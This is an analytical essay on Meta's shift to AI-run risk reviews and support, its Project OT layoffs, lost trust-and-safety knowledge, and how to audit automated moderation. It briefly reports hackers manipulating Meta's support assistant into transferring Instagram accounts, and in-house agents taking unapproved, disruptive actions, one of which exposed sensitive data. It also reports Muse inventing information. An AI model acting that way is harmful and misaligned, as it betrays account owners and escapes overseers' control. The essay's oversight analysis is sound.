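Meta's reports provide little information about wrongful bans because their estimates of mistakes count pieces of content, not accounts. Ten thousand wrongful bans would look negligible beside tens of millions of wrongly removed posts, but a person who loses an account may lose years of photographs, a business's customers and the ability to contact friends. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to its first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

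Meta has made some lesser penalties easier to undo. Users can clear a first minor violation by completing a short lesson about the rules, and in three months of 2025 this removed more than two million strikes from their records. Of the users who answered whether they had known the rule, nearly half said they hadn't. In December 2025 Meta also said it would keep reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it wasn't still enforcing rules it had abolished.

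For more serious account problems, Meta increasingly relies on an AI support assistant, which typically answers within five seconds. This could help many people who previously got no answer, and Meta says most users who gave feedback liked it. But Hutchinson reports that in 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. The attack affected about 20,000 accounts. Any assistant that can restore access to accounts carries this risk, so Meta needs people who can investigate when an owner and a thief tell conflicting stories.

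## Meta's internal risk reviews and AI agents

An assistant that can restore access to accounts is the kind of product Meta's staff used to examine before launch. For years, teams of reviewers checked the company's own decisions by assessing whether a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm children or help false and abusive posts spread. In 2025, Meta began handing most of that work to AI too.

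### How a review could stop a launch

Meta called these checks privacy and integrity reviews. It has had to review products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, according to current and former employees in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). A product team couldn't release a feature to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it.

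Internal documents obtained by NPR describe a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

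Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the decisions its software made. The documents show that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. That doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's reply, because many changes in those areas are trivial.

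Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that AI could reduce duplicated work and that a company can't be both fast and careful without it, though people still need to check the results. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried, saying that product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Better AI may not solve this, because a system that relies on a team's answers can't assess a risk the team leaves out.

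In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with automation had made results more accurate and reliable. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes the company as saying that, because of such improvements, "we don't need as many roles".

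The layoffs may have affected only a small part of the organisation, which Meta describes as dozens of teams. The company also has privacy specialists inside its product groups, lawyers who advise on reviews, and an independent board committee that meets at least four times a year. But a committee that meets so seldom can hardly examine individual launches, which was the job of most of the people laid off.

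### Recognising a new risk

By March 2026, Meta was describing a larger role for people than NPR's documents did. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) says that in most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and important problems. Meta may have added human checks since 2025, or the experts may double-check only a sample.

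Sending novel cases to experts works only if somebody recognises that a case is novel. A questionnaire covers only the risks its writers thought of. A team building a support chatbot could truthfully answer that the chatbot collects no new personal data, but the form might not include a question about whether a stranger could talk it into handing over someone's account.

Audits may miss many of the changes that software wrongly approves. Suppose Meta considers 1,000 product changes, 50 of which carry a new kind of risk. Product teams send 100 changes to human experts, including 40 of the 50, so software approves the other 10 along with 890 routine changes. If auditors recheck a random 5% of the software's 900 decisions, they have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the 10. The software's accuracy would still be 98.9%, assuming it decided every routine case correctly. Auditors would do better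 to choose cases that look unusual, but that again requires people who can recognize them.

EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that assessing risk requires expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. It also notes that Meta changed its rules for chatbots only after news outlets reported that they were having sexual conversations with minors. This example is a better argument for outside scrutiny than for human reviewers, because the fault was in Meta's own policy. An AI reviewer applying that policy correctly would approve the same behaviour, and a human reviewer following it might too.

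Meta planned to leave decisions about products and user data in the EU with its Irish headquarters, so European users may have kept more human review than others. If Meta published privacy incidents by region, outsiders could compare the two systems, although differences in law and products would complicate the comparison.

### Project OT

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met senior colleagues in Hawaii and planned for AI to take over far more of the company's work. Under the plan, code-named Project OT for Organization Transformation, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee them. Katie Paul revealed the plan in a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based on internal documents and interviews with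 more than 20 people.

Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that Meta executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. A human-resources executive projected that total layoffs could equal or exceed the roughly 25% of staff the company had cut three years earlier. The layoffs would come in two waves, in May and November.

Meta confirmed that the project existed and that its most drastic scenarios cut some teams by up to 60%. But it said it had excluded several major units, had always allowed for moving people to other jobs in the scenarios, and had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Companies do explore scenarios they never expect to carry out, so the 60% figure shows only what executives were willing to consider.

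The new structure would replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all called "builders". One senior leader would oversee 30 to 50 employees, with fewer managers in between. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods, but their leaders had no formal management authority. One complained of lacking both the training and the tools of a manager, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. A pod leader might notice that an agent was doing damage but lack the authority to make colleagues stop using it.

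On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The May layoffs went ahead the next day, and about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, lost their jobs. A source told NPR that Meta was moving another 7,000 people to teams working on AI (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026). Together, the two groups made up nearly a fifth of the company, close to the 20% that Sinkewicz (2026) estimates in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*.

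A transfer can disrupt the team an engineer leaves as much as a layoff does. Orosz (2026) reports in *The Pulse*, part of a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta's infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling for AI training, and that some teams shrank by 30% to 40% overall. Transfers are easier to undo, though, and Meta later let some of these engineers return to their old teams.

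### More code and more incidents

Reuters reported internal Meta figures showing that AI had greatly increased the amount of code but had done much less for users. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, gave the figure on code in an internal post. Meta declined to comment, according to TechSpot.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
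| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time staff spent responding to those incidents | +70% |

The 40% rise in incidents has to be compared with the growth in output. If Meta had made 1,000 code changes, shipped 100 features and had 10 major incidents a year earlier, the reported growth would bring those figures to 3,200, 136 and 14. Incidents per code change would have fallen by more than half, while incidents per feature would hardly have changed. Incidents per feature is the more useful measure, because a company can generate any amount of code that does nothing for users. On that measure, Meta's products weren't noticeably more prone to incidents, but AI hadn't made them safer either.

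The rise in response time is more troubling. If the 70% refers to total time, staff took about a fifth longer to handle each incident than before. The faults may have been harder to understand because no person had written the code, or the engineers who knew the systems may have moved to other work. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

They do show a problem with cutting teams because of such tools. If total response time rises by 70% while a team loses 30% of its members, each remaining person spends about 2.4 times as long on incidents as before. With a 60% cut, it would be more than four times as long. The team would then have less time to build features or supervise the agents, unless the agents learned to handle the incidents themselves.

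Staff had warned about the agents before the layoffs. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" linked to the growth in AI-generated code. In April, staff wrote in another internal post that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". This is more direct evidence against the agents than the total number of incidents, which includes failures unrelated to them.

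In one known case, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent took an action nobody had approved. This exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who didn't have permission to see it, according to Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Meta confirmed the incident but said no user data had been mishandled. The episode set off a major security alert, so Meta's safeguards worked to some extent, but only after the data had been exposed.

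### Why Meta called off the second wave

Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed course, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). By 19 May, Zuckerberg had at least three reasons to hesitate: internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected gains, employees were in open revolt, and some investors doubted that the company's spending on AI was paying off.

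The weak results are a plausible reason because Zuckerberg later acknowledged them. In July, he told staff that agents hadn't improved as quickly over the previous four months as executives had expected, and that the bets on a new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" (Marneedi, 2026). The article's headline, *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*, goes too far, since the quoted remarks are about agents and the new structure, not whether the layoffs worked. Zuckerberg also still expected the technology to improve within three to six months, so the company had only postponed its hopes for agents.

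The protest had several causes. Reports in March that Meta might lay off a fifth or more of its workforce frightened employees, and executives mostly avoided discussing the reports. The company then required American employees to have software on their devices that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, which led many to believe they were training their replacements. Employees filled internal forums with complaints, and some confronted Bosworth directly. The share of favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Meta later paused the tracking, which is clearer evidence than the cancelled layoffs that it responded to pressure.

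If the data and the protest did influence the decision, both came from people Meta still employed. Engineers had to connect the disruptions with the agents and write warnings that executives might not welcome. The protesters needed an internal forum and enough confidence to use it. Splitting the layoffs into two waves also helped, because Meta could still reverse its plan for the second. Had it made all the cuts in May, it could have responded to the same evidence only by hiring people back.

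Meta has not reversed its automation of risk reviews in the same way, possibly because failures in those reviews are harder to count. Engineers see an outage and record an incident when an agent breaks a server, but a product may work as designed until somebody abuses it in a way the risk review missed.

### Instagram and Muse

In June 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The assistant could change the email address linked to an account without properly checking that the person asking owned it. The hackers also got into the dormant account of the Obama White House, according to TechSpot.

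The assistant clearly contributed to the breach, but it is unclear what part layoffs played. Orosz presents the breach as one result of a period in which Meta laid off or reassigned many engineers. That is possible, since teams that had just lost people may have been slower to notice the attack or fix the fault. But the basic mistake was letting software hand over accounts without reliable proof of ownership, and Meta may have made that mistake well before May. An experienced security reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting it, whether or not an AI system had reviewed the product first.

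More privacy problems appeared after Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for consumers, in September 2026. People downloaded it more than 10 million times in about two months. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported getting messages from Muse about childcare they hadn't requested, products they hadn't ordered and bank balances that weren't theirs. One employee feared that Muse was sending out other people's bank details. It may instead have invented the balances, as it had invented information about purchases. That would be a less serious breach of privacy, but still a bad fault in an assistant that people trust with their affairs. The posts are too few to show how common either problem was.

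Another employee was alarmed when Muse sent a reminder to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protects a message between phones, but the receiving phone may display the text in a notification, where other software with permission can read it. A colleague found that Muse had this permission by default on Android phones. An ordinary privacy review could have caught this, because what an app may read without asking is among the most basic questions in such a review.

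## What departing staff took with them: institutional knowledge

An experienced privacy reviewer asks what an app can read by default, often because an earlier product got this wrong. If the company adds the question to its review form, the next reviewer will ask it too. But safety staff also know a great deal that nobody has written into a form, a rule or training data. This institutional knowledge includes the reasons for past decisions, the habits of particular abusers, the meaning of new slang and the names of people to call in an emergency.

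### What the rules leave out

A written rule seldom records the alternatives its authors rejected. Del Harvey, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, gave Blackwell an example. Friends of Dick Costolo, the chief executive until 2015, had told him that Twitter could drop its Block button once it introduced Mute. Harvey thought this was a terrible idea. The company went ahead, then reversed the change about six hours later. Someone who remembers this can warn a later executive who thinks the two buttons are redundant.

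Staff also know what a rule is for. A researcher told Blackwell that a policy expresses an intention, which somebody has to turn into steps for reviewers, and that the gap between the two can be large. For example, if the intention is to protect people from racist abuse, reviewers might be told to remove posts that contain certain slurs. Reviewers who follow that step will also remove screenshots in which victims show the abuse they received, a problem that one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described. A reviewer who knows the intention is more likely to notice the mistake.

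Some of this knowledge is local. Another interviewee described posts about women driving in Saudi Arabia. Leaving such a post up wouldn't change Saudi law, but it might get the woman concerned killed, so staff had to find a way to remove it when she asked. The post may not have broken any rule, in which case a reviewer who knew only the rules would have had no reason to take it down.

Companies sometimes rely on very few people for such judgements. CJR's *Black in Moderation* (2023), by a former policy expert at Twitter and Twitch, draws on interviews with six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety. None considered themselves an expert on race, but all said colleagues had treated them as experts on anti-Black hate speech or slurs. Several had advised superiors on whether to treat two spellings of the same slur alike. If those people leave, the rule stays in force, but nobody may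 remember why.

Writing knowledge down doesn't guarantee that a company will use it. One of Blackwell's participants, from the Middle East, brought together groups from several countries to compile dictionaries of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook. They did this without pay and never saw the company apply the results. Facebook may have used the dictionaries without telling them. But someone inside the company has to add a list of slurs to the software and update it when the slang changes.

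### Whom to call

Twitter laid off staff on 4 November 2022, four days before the American midterm elections. Those laid off included people due to be on call that weekend to watch for foreign disinformation and spam, a former employee says in The Washington Post's *Musk-helmed Twitter dubbed cruel, toxic by staffers as pink slips pile up* (2022). A national party committee reported waiting hours for replies from its contacts at the company. Common Cause, a voting rights group, normally got an answer within one to three hours. After the layoffs, Twitter would say it was looking into a report and then not reply for days, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Twitter slow to act on misleading U.S. election content*.

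The timing makes the layoffs the most likely cause, but lost knowledge may not have been the main problem. Twitter had also restricted employees' access to its moderation tools that week, so some remaining staff knew what to do but didn't have the access to do it. Groups like Common Cause also probably sent more reports than usual just before an election.

Outside experts also lose touch with companies for reasons other than layoffs. In 404 Media's *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?*, Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised several platforms on intimate images, says her work with Twitch ended when her contacts there lost their jobs. But she had not worked with Facebook in any meaningful way since 2018, long before its large layoffs. Meta told 404 Media that it had about 40,000 people on safety and security, twice as many as in 2018. A company can evidently add thousands of staff and still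 let its relationships with experts lapse if management no longer wants their advice.

Formal channels can make these relationships less dependent on individuals. X's disbanded advisory council was one such channel. The DSA created another by giving priority to reports of illegal content from approved organisations, called trusted flaggers. A charity with this status doesn't need a personal contact at the platform, but it still needs its own staff. The title of *There is literally zero funding* (2026), an interview study with eight people at such organisations, suggests that money is short.

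### What staff told researchers

Blackwell's study is useful as a baseline because it took place in June and July 2022, before Musk bought Twitter. The 33 participants, who had a combined 230 years of experience, came from technology companies, universities and non-profits. In six online workshops, they listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped the existing process, and then redesigned it as if money and technology were no constraint.

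Companies were reportedly losing knowledge even before the layoffs. A former Meta researcher said many people on some of Facebook's safety teams stayed no more than a year. Others blamed turnover on burnout or on companies hiring away each other's staff. A Meta researcher said that hundreds of machine-learning models interacted in ways that nobody understood, even inside the company. Some of the confusion that insiders report today may therefore predate the layoffs.

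For *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 safety professionals from gaming, online marketplaces and AI platforms to study the profession after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, the difficulties they described included policy wording that often doesn't fit real cases and their dependence on other teams. Both suggest that a departure can also make colleagues' work harder, because they lose someone who could interpret a policy or get another team to act.

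Some of Moran's interviewees also thought companies were testing how little moderation they could get away with. Others expected advertisers to force companies to keep their safety teams. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, thinks this second group overestimated the profession's influence, since some advertisers seem to have returned to X.

*We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (Roberts, Wood and Eadon, 2023) draws on interviews with 19 members of a chat platform's safety team in 2020. New employees had 60 days of classes and shadowing, first watching experienced colleagues work and then working while colleagues watched. Before deleting a very large chat room, a moderator had to get a colleague's agreement in a channel for second opinions. These practices seem to have worked well enough for the team to grow quickly, since ten of the 19 had been there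 for seven months or less. But they rely on experienced employees' time, so a company that lays those employees off also loses the people who train new staff.

| Study | Participants | Main limit on their testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 19 people on one team | Their employer treated them unusually well |
| Blackwell | 33 people in companies, universities and non-profits | Blackwell first approached people she already knew |
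| CJR | Six Black Americans in safety roles | Some people withdrew after their interviews |
| Shulruff and Menking | 47 current or former safety professionals | All but two still worked in technology |
| Moran and colleagues | 20 safety professionals | A small group, interviewed about an upheaval in their own profession |

None of these studies measured how much knowledge a company lost. They also rely on people with a stake in the answer, since someone who has just lost a job has reason to think it mattered. *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes laid-off workers' belief that their efforts to prevent harm will probably weaken or stop. These workers may be right, but they can no longer see inside the company to check.

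Other pressures keep critics quiet. In *It's an especially bad time*, a former Twitch employee spoke to Duffy anonymously for fear of losing severance pay. Only one of Blackwell's 16 named participants worked for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 anonymous ones. Current employees are best placed to say whether their teams still cope, and some don't sound alarmed. At a professional conference in 2025, safety workers told Platformer that their own jobs had stayed mostly the same despite the big policy changes.

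### How organisations forget

Researchers have measured forgetting mainly in factories, where they can count the hours of work each product takes. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards got faster with practice, but recent practice counted for much more than old practice. The estimates implied that a yard kept about 75% of its know-how from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have kept about 3% (0.75¹²) after a year.

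*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) found a much slower loss in Lockheed's production of a passenger jet, where the company kept about 96% of its know-how each month, or about 61% after a year. Estimates of 3% and 61% are too far apart for either to be applied to a safety team. Both also reflect every way that experience loses value, not just departures. In moderation, knowledge of a spammer's tricks goes out of date when the spammer changes them, even if the whole team stays.

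Written procedures can limit the harm from staff departures in some kinds of work. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed 268 shops of an American retail chain for four years. Shops that lost more employees generally had lower profits and worse customer service, but the effect was smaller where managers kept closely to set procedures. Procedures probably help in the same way with a reviewer's routine decisions. Documentation would preserve less of an investigator's work on a new kind of fraud, because there is no procedure for it yet.

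The size of a cut also matters, because colleagues' knowledge overlaps. If a company lays off a share *f* of a team at random and replaces nobody, the chance of losing all *k* people who know a certain fact is roughly *f* to the power *k*. The table applies this formula to three of Twitter's cuts between October 2022 and May 2023.

| Group and share lost | One person knew it | Two people knew it | Three people knew it |
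|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted reviewers, 12% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Twitter's own reviewers, 52% | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| Safety engineers, 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

When three people know something, ordinary turnover rarely removes all three, but a random cut of 80% does so about half the time. Layoffs aren't random, and a careful company could keep at least one person who understands each system. But Twitter halved its workforce within about a week of the purchase, which left managers little time to find out who knew what.

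### Knowledge that was wrong, or that moved elsewhere

Some of the staff's knowledge and habits were not worth keeping. Twitter's old team had left most hateful tweets online. Blackwell's participants complained that Americans write most of the rules for users around the world. At the chat platform that Roberts and colleagues studied, an analyst described a debate of an hour or more about false claims of election fraud. The analyst said that nearly everyone on the team leaned left, and wondered whether this made them too emotional about right-wing chat rooms, or whether they were being too lenient to avoid looking biased. New people might have seen the question more clearly. But a layoff removes good habits along with bad ones, and it can also remove the people who question a team's assumptions.

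Some of the knowledge that left with staff is still in use elsewhere. Katie Harbath, who used to work at Facebook, runs a consultancy, and two other former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for trust and safety workers. Seven of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees were working as consultants. Some former staff have presumably joined regulators, which need people who know how platforms operate. Jackson also points to suppliers that are developing their own AI and expertise, and to ROOST, a set of open-source safety tools. These could help small platforms that could never have afforded a large team.

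The old employer may benefit much less. A former employee working as a consultant can explain how romance scams work, but no longer knows which of the platform's classifiers is failing. Confidentiality agreements also limit what former staff can tell anyone else. No published count shows where most of the laid-off staff went, so how much of their expertise is still in use is unknown.

Language models may be the best remedy for lost institutional knowledge. A model could search many years of past decisions in seconds, while even a veteran remembers only some of them. Mazzoni and Failla provide some support with their finding that past decisions can help a model choose the right rule. A company with good records could use a model to give new reviewers much of the knowledge that once took years to learn.

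The records would have to include reasons, though. The team's debate about election fraud ended with warnings to some users, but the analyst didn't think the team had reached a real conclusion. If the company logged only the warnings, a model would treat them as a clear precedent even though the team had been unsure. Recording the disagreement would take a few minutes, but it is much harder to write down a contact's trust or an investigator's sense that a new account belongs to a past offender.

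### Measuring the loss

No company counts the problems that nobody raised because the employees who would have warned about them had left. Companies do collect removal counts, which reflect changes in enforcement, and reply times, which reflect slower responses to abuse, though both figures have many faults. Outsiders see only occasional signs of lost knowledge, such as X's incorrect and incomplete answers to the Australian regulator, or the Meta employee who went looking for teams that no longer existed.

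Even a clear failure to notice abuse may not be the result of losing experienced staff. In KQED's *With Mass Social Media Layoffs, Researchers Warn of Rise in Hate Speech*, an outside researcher says that use of a racial slur rose by 500% when Musk took over Twitter, and that the company's staff didn't notice until the basketball player LeBron James drew attention to it. The rise began as soon as Musk arrived, about a week before the mass layoffs, so much of the old team was probably still there.

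A company could measure some of the lost knowledge by giving staff a set of difficult old cases, with the outcomes removed, before and after a layoff. It could compare how often they reached a sound decision, how long they took, and whether they knew whom to call. It could also count how often it repeats mistakes it had already fixed. Both measures need a baseline from before the layoff, which a company has no time to collect if it makes cuts the week after announcing them.

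## Keeping people able to oversee automated systems

A company that plans its cuts can decide which abilities it has to keep. It needs people who can do the work themselves. X restricted nearly 10,000 posts from the Netherlands but listed no reviewers who spoke Dutch. Those people need to check a random sample of the system's decisions, which could have stopped Amazon from sending NCMEC more than a million false reports. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system, which the leaders of Meta's new pods lacked. Outsiders need a way to reach a person. In the week of an election, Common Cause waited days for Twitter to act on its reports.

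The people who check the sample should judge each case before seeing the software's decision, or they may simply agree with it. They should also report to someone other than the manager whose system they are checking.

Authority to stop a system is little use without something to put in its place. If a platform switched off its spam filter, users would get far more spam. While engineers fix the fault, the platform could go back to an older version or have people review the most serious cases, but it can only do the second if it has kept reviewers.

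### A minimum audit

Suppose a platform's software is wrong in 2% of its removals, and the company wants to notice if that rises to 3%. It can compare random samples from two periods, such as successive quarters. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, each sample needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

decisions. The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices. If nothing has changed, there is a 5% chance that the comparison will show a difference anyway (5% significance). If the error rate really has risen to 3%, there is an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). With these numbers, n is about 3,800. At one minute per decision, that is 64 hours of work, or about 11 days for one reviewer.

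This takes little reviewer time, but it produces only one result for the whole platform, and that average could hide a fault in Portuguese or in the rules on threats. The EU has 24 official languages, and a large platform might have 10 main policy areas, which makes 240 combinations. Auditing all 240 means checking about 916,000 decisions a quarter, which takes 15,300 hours. After leave, training and meetings, a full-time reviewer who has 300 hours a quarter for this work can check 18,000 decisions, so the company needs about 51 of them.

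Meta, which reports more than 15,000 reviewers, could staff such an audit with about 0.3% of them. X would need 4% of the 1,275 reviewers it listed in 2024. Finding the right people would be harder for X than paying them, because the audit needs about two reviewers for each language and X listed only one person whose main language was Italian.

Even this audit misses one in five rises of the size it is designed to detect. If nothing changes, about 12 of the 240 comparisons will show a difference by chance, and half of those will look like improvements. The company could draw a second sample for those 12, which would add about 5% to the work. In the smallest languages, some policy areas may not have 3,800 removals in a quarter, so reviewers could check every one and still be unable to tell a real rise from chance.

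### Why better software needs a larger sample

The more accurate a system is, the more decisions reviewers must check to detect the same proportional rise in its error rate. The table shows how many decisions each sample needs to detect a 50% rise at different levels of accuracy.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Decisions per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 1,900 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
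| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,100 |

Each sample must contain roughly 75 mistakes for reviewers to distinguish a 50% rise in the error rate from chance. If a system makes a tenth as many errors, they must therefore read about ten times as many decisions to detect the same proportional rise.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 1.2% takes a review of only about 1,100 decisions, so a company could reasonably choose to check only for rises of a full percentage point. It would then be likely to miss a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%, which would mean 100,000 more wrongful removals a quarter if it removes 50 million posts in that time. Large platforms have an advantage because the required sample size barely depends on how many decisions the system makes. A platform with ten times as many removals can use the same 51 reviewers.

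Auditing what the software misses takes far larger samples. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, the classifier misses 10,000 violations a day. To detect a rise to 15,000, reviewers would have to read about 784,000 randomly chosen posts, out of those left up, from each of the two periods being compared. Ranking posts by how suspicious they look makes the search easier. In Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter data, half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%, so a reviewer would find hate there about 16 times as often as in a random sample. The other half would be spread among the remaining tweets, where only a random check can find what the ranking software doesn't recognise.

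### Cheaper designs

The company could test each language and each policy area without testing every combination. Five reviewers could check the roughly 92,000 decisions needed, with 3,800 per language spread evenly over the 10 policy areas. They would notice if moderation got worse for Portuguese overall or for threats overall. But if it got worse only for threats in Portuguese, the error rate for those decisions would have to rise from 2% to 12% before the Portuguese average reached 3%.

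Another option is to audit a fourth of the combinations every three months. This takes 13 reviewers, but a fault may last most of a year before anyone audits the combination where it occurs.

AI can do part of the checking, but how much work this saves depends on what the company does with the decisions the AI approves. Suppose a second model rechecks the sample and flags 5% of decisions as doubtful, including three quarters of the mistakes. If people check only the flagged decisions, they read about 190 per combination instead of 3,800, and three reviewers can handle the whole audit. But if a new fault raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, and the second model shares that fault and flags none of the extra mistakes, the reviewers will see no change.

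To detect this fault, people would also need to read about 1,470 random decisions that the model had approved, bringing the total to about 1,660 per combination, or 22 reviewers for the whole audit. AI assistance still saves more than half the work in this example, which is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't save 95%. The studies of correlated errors suggest that shared blind spots are common enough to justify the larger team.

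### Losing the skill to check

These calculations assume that auditors are good at the work, but automation takes away much of their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. A company automates a task because a machine does it better, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Operators who seldom control the process by hand get worse at it, but they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the task is hardest.

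Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch a screen effectively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the work by doing it themselves, but their successors won't have that experience. Platforms are in this position now, because many of the specialists who check their models learned the rules when people still made most decisions.

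The most direct evidence that using AI can weaken this kind of skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

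The margin of error around this 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the fall is probably not due to chance. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study wasn't randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. Once doctors had the software, they may have chosen to work without it on particular kinds of patients. The decline remained after the study adjusted for some differences.

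A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software during colonoscopies and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, that final share was not significantly different from the first.

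Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect on them. The result for experienced doctors is more reliable. It makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible.

Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less far across the screen when software is marking polyps, a habit that might carry over into examinations without it.

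Moderation is closer to the Polish situation, since an auditor would normally work with AI and only sometimes judge cases without it. No one knows whether the effect is as strong for reading posts as for watching video. A cautious company would have its experts judge some cases unaided every week, and the audit already supplies such cases. Instead of employing 51 permanent auditors, the company could have about 510 people spend one week a quarter on the audit, so that many more people stay in practice. It could also mix in old cases with known answers to check whether people are still paying attention, much as airports project images of weapons onto luggage scans.

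### What the law requires

European and British law already contains several duties of this kind.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20 | Users' complaints about platforms' moderation decisions | Qualified staff supervise the outcome, and software can't decide alone | February 2024, earlier for the largest platforms |
| Ofcom's codes under Britain's Online Safety Act | Moderation by large or riskier services | Enough resources and training to enforce the service's rules and meet its own targets | March 2025 for illegal content |
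| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | People can understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 for most listed uses |

The DSA's rule applies to complaints but not to first decisions, so a platform may remove millions of posts with no person involved. It also sets no standard for how much attention a reviewer must give a complaint. A reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after six seconds might comply with the rule's wording while doing little to serve its purpose.

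Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, more than 12,000 of them eligible for review, according to Courthouse News. It handled nine times as many eligible cases in the last month of that year as in the first. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026) reports that when users complained that a platform had refused to remove hate speech, the Centre overturned the platform's decision 70% of the time. This means the platforms' own review left many mistakes uncorrected, although, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the figure isn't the error rate for all refusals.

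The Centre also said platforms had obstructed its reviews of suspended accounts by withholding evidence. Outside reviewers can do little unless someone at the platform sends them that evidence.

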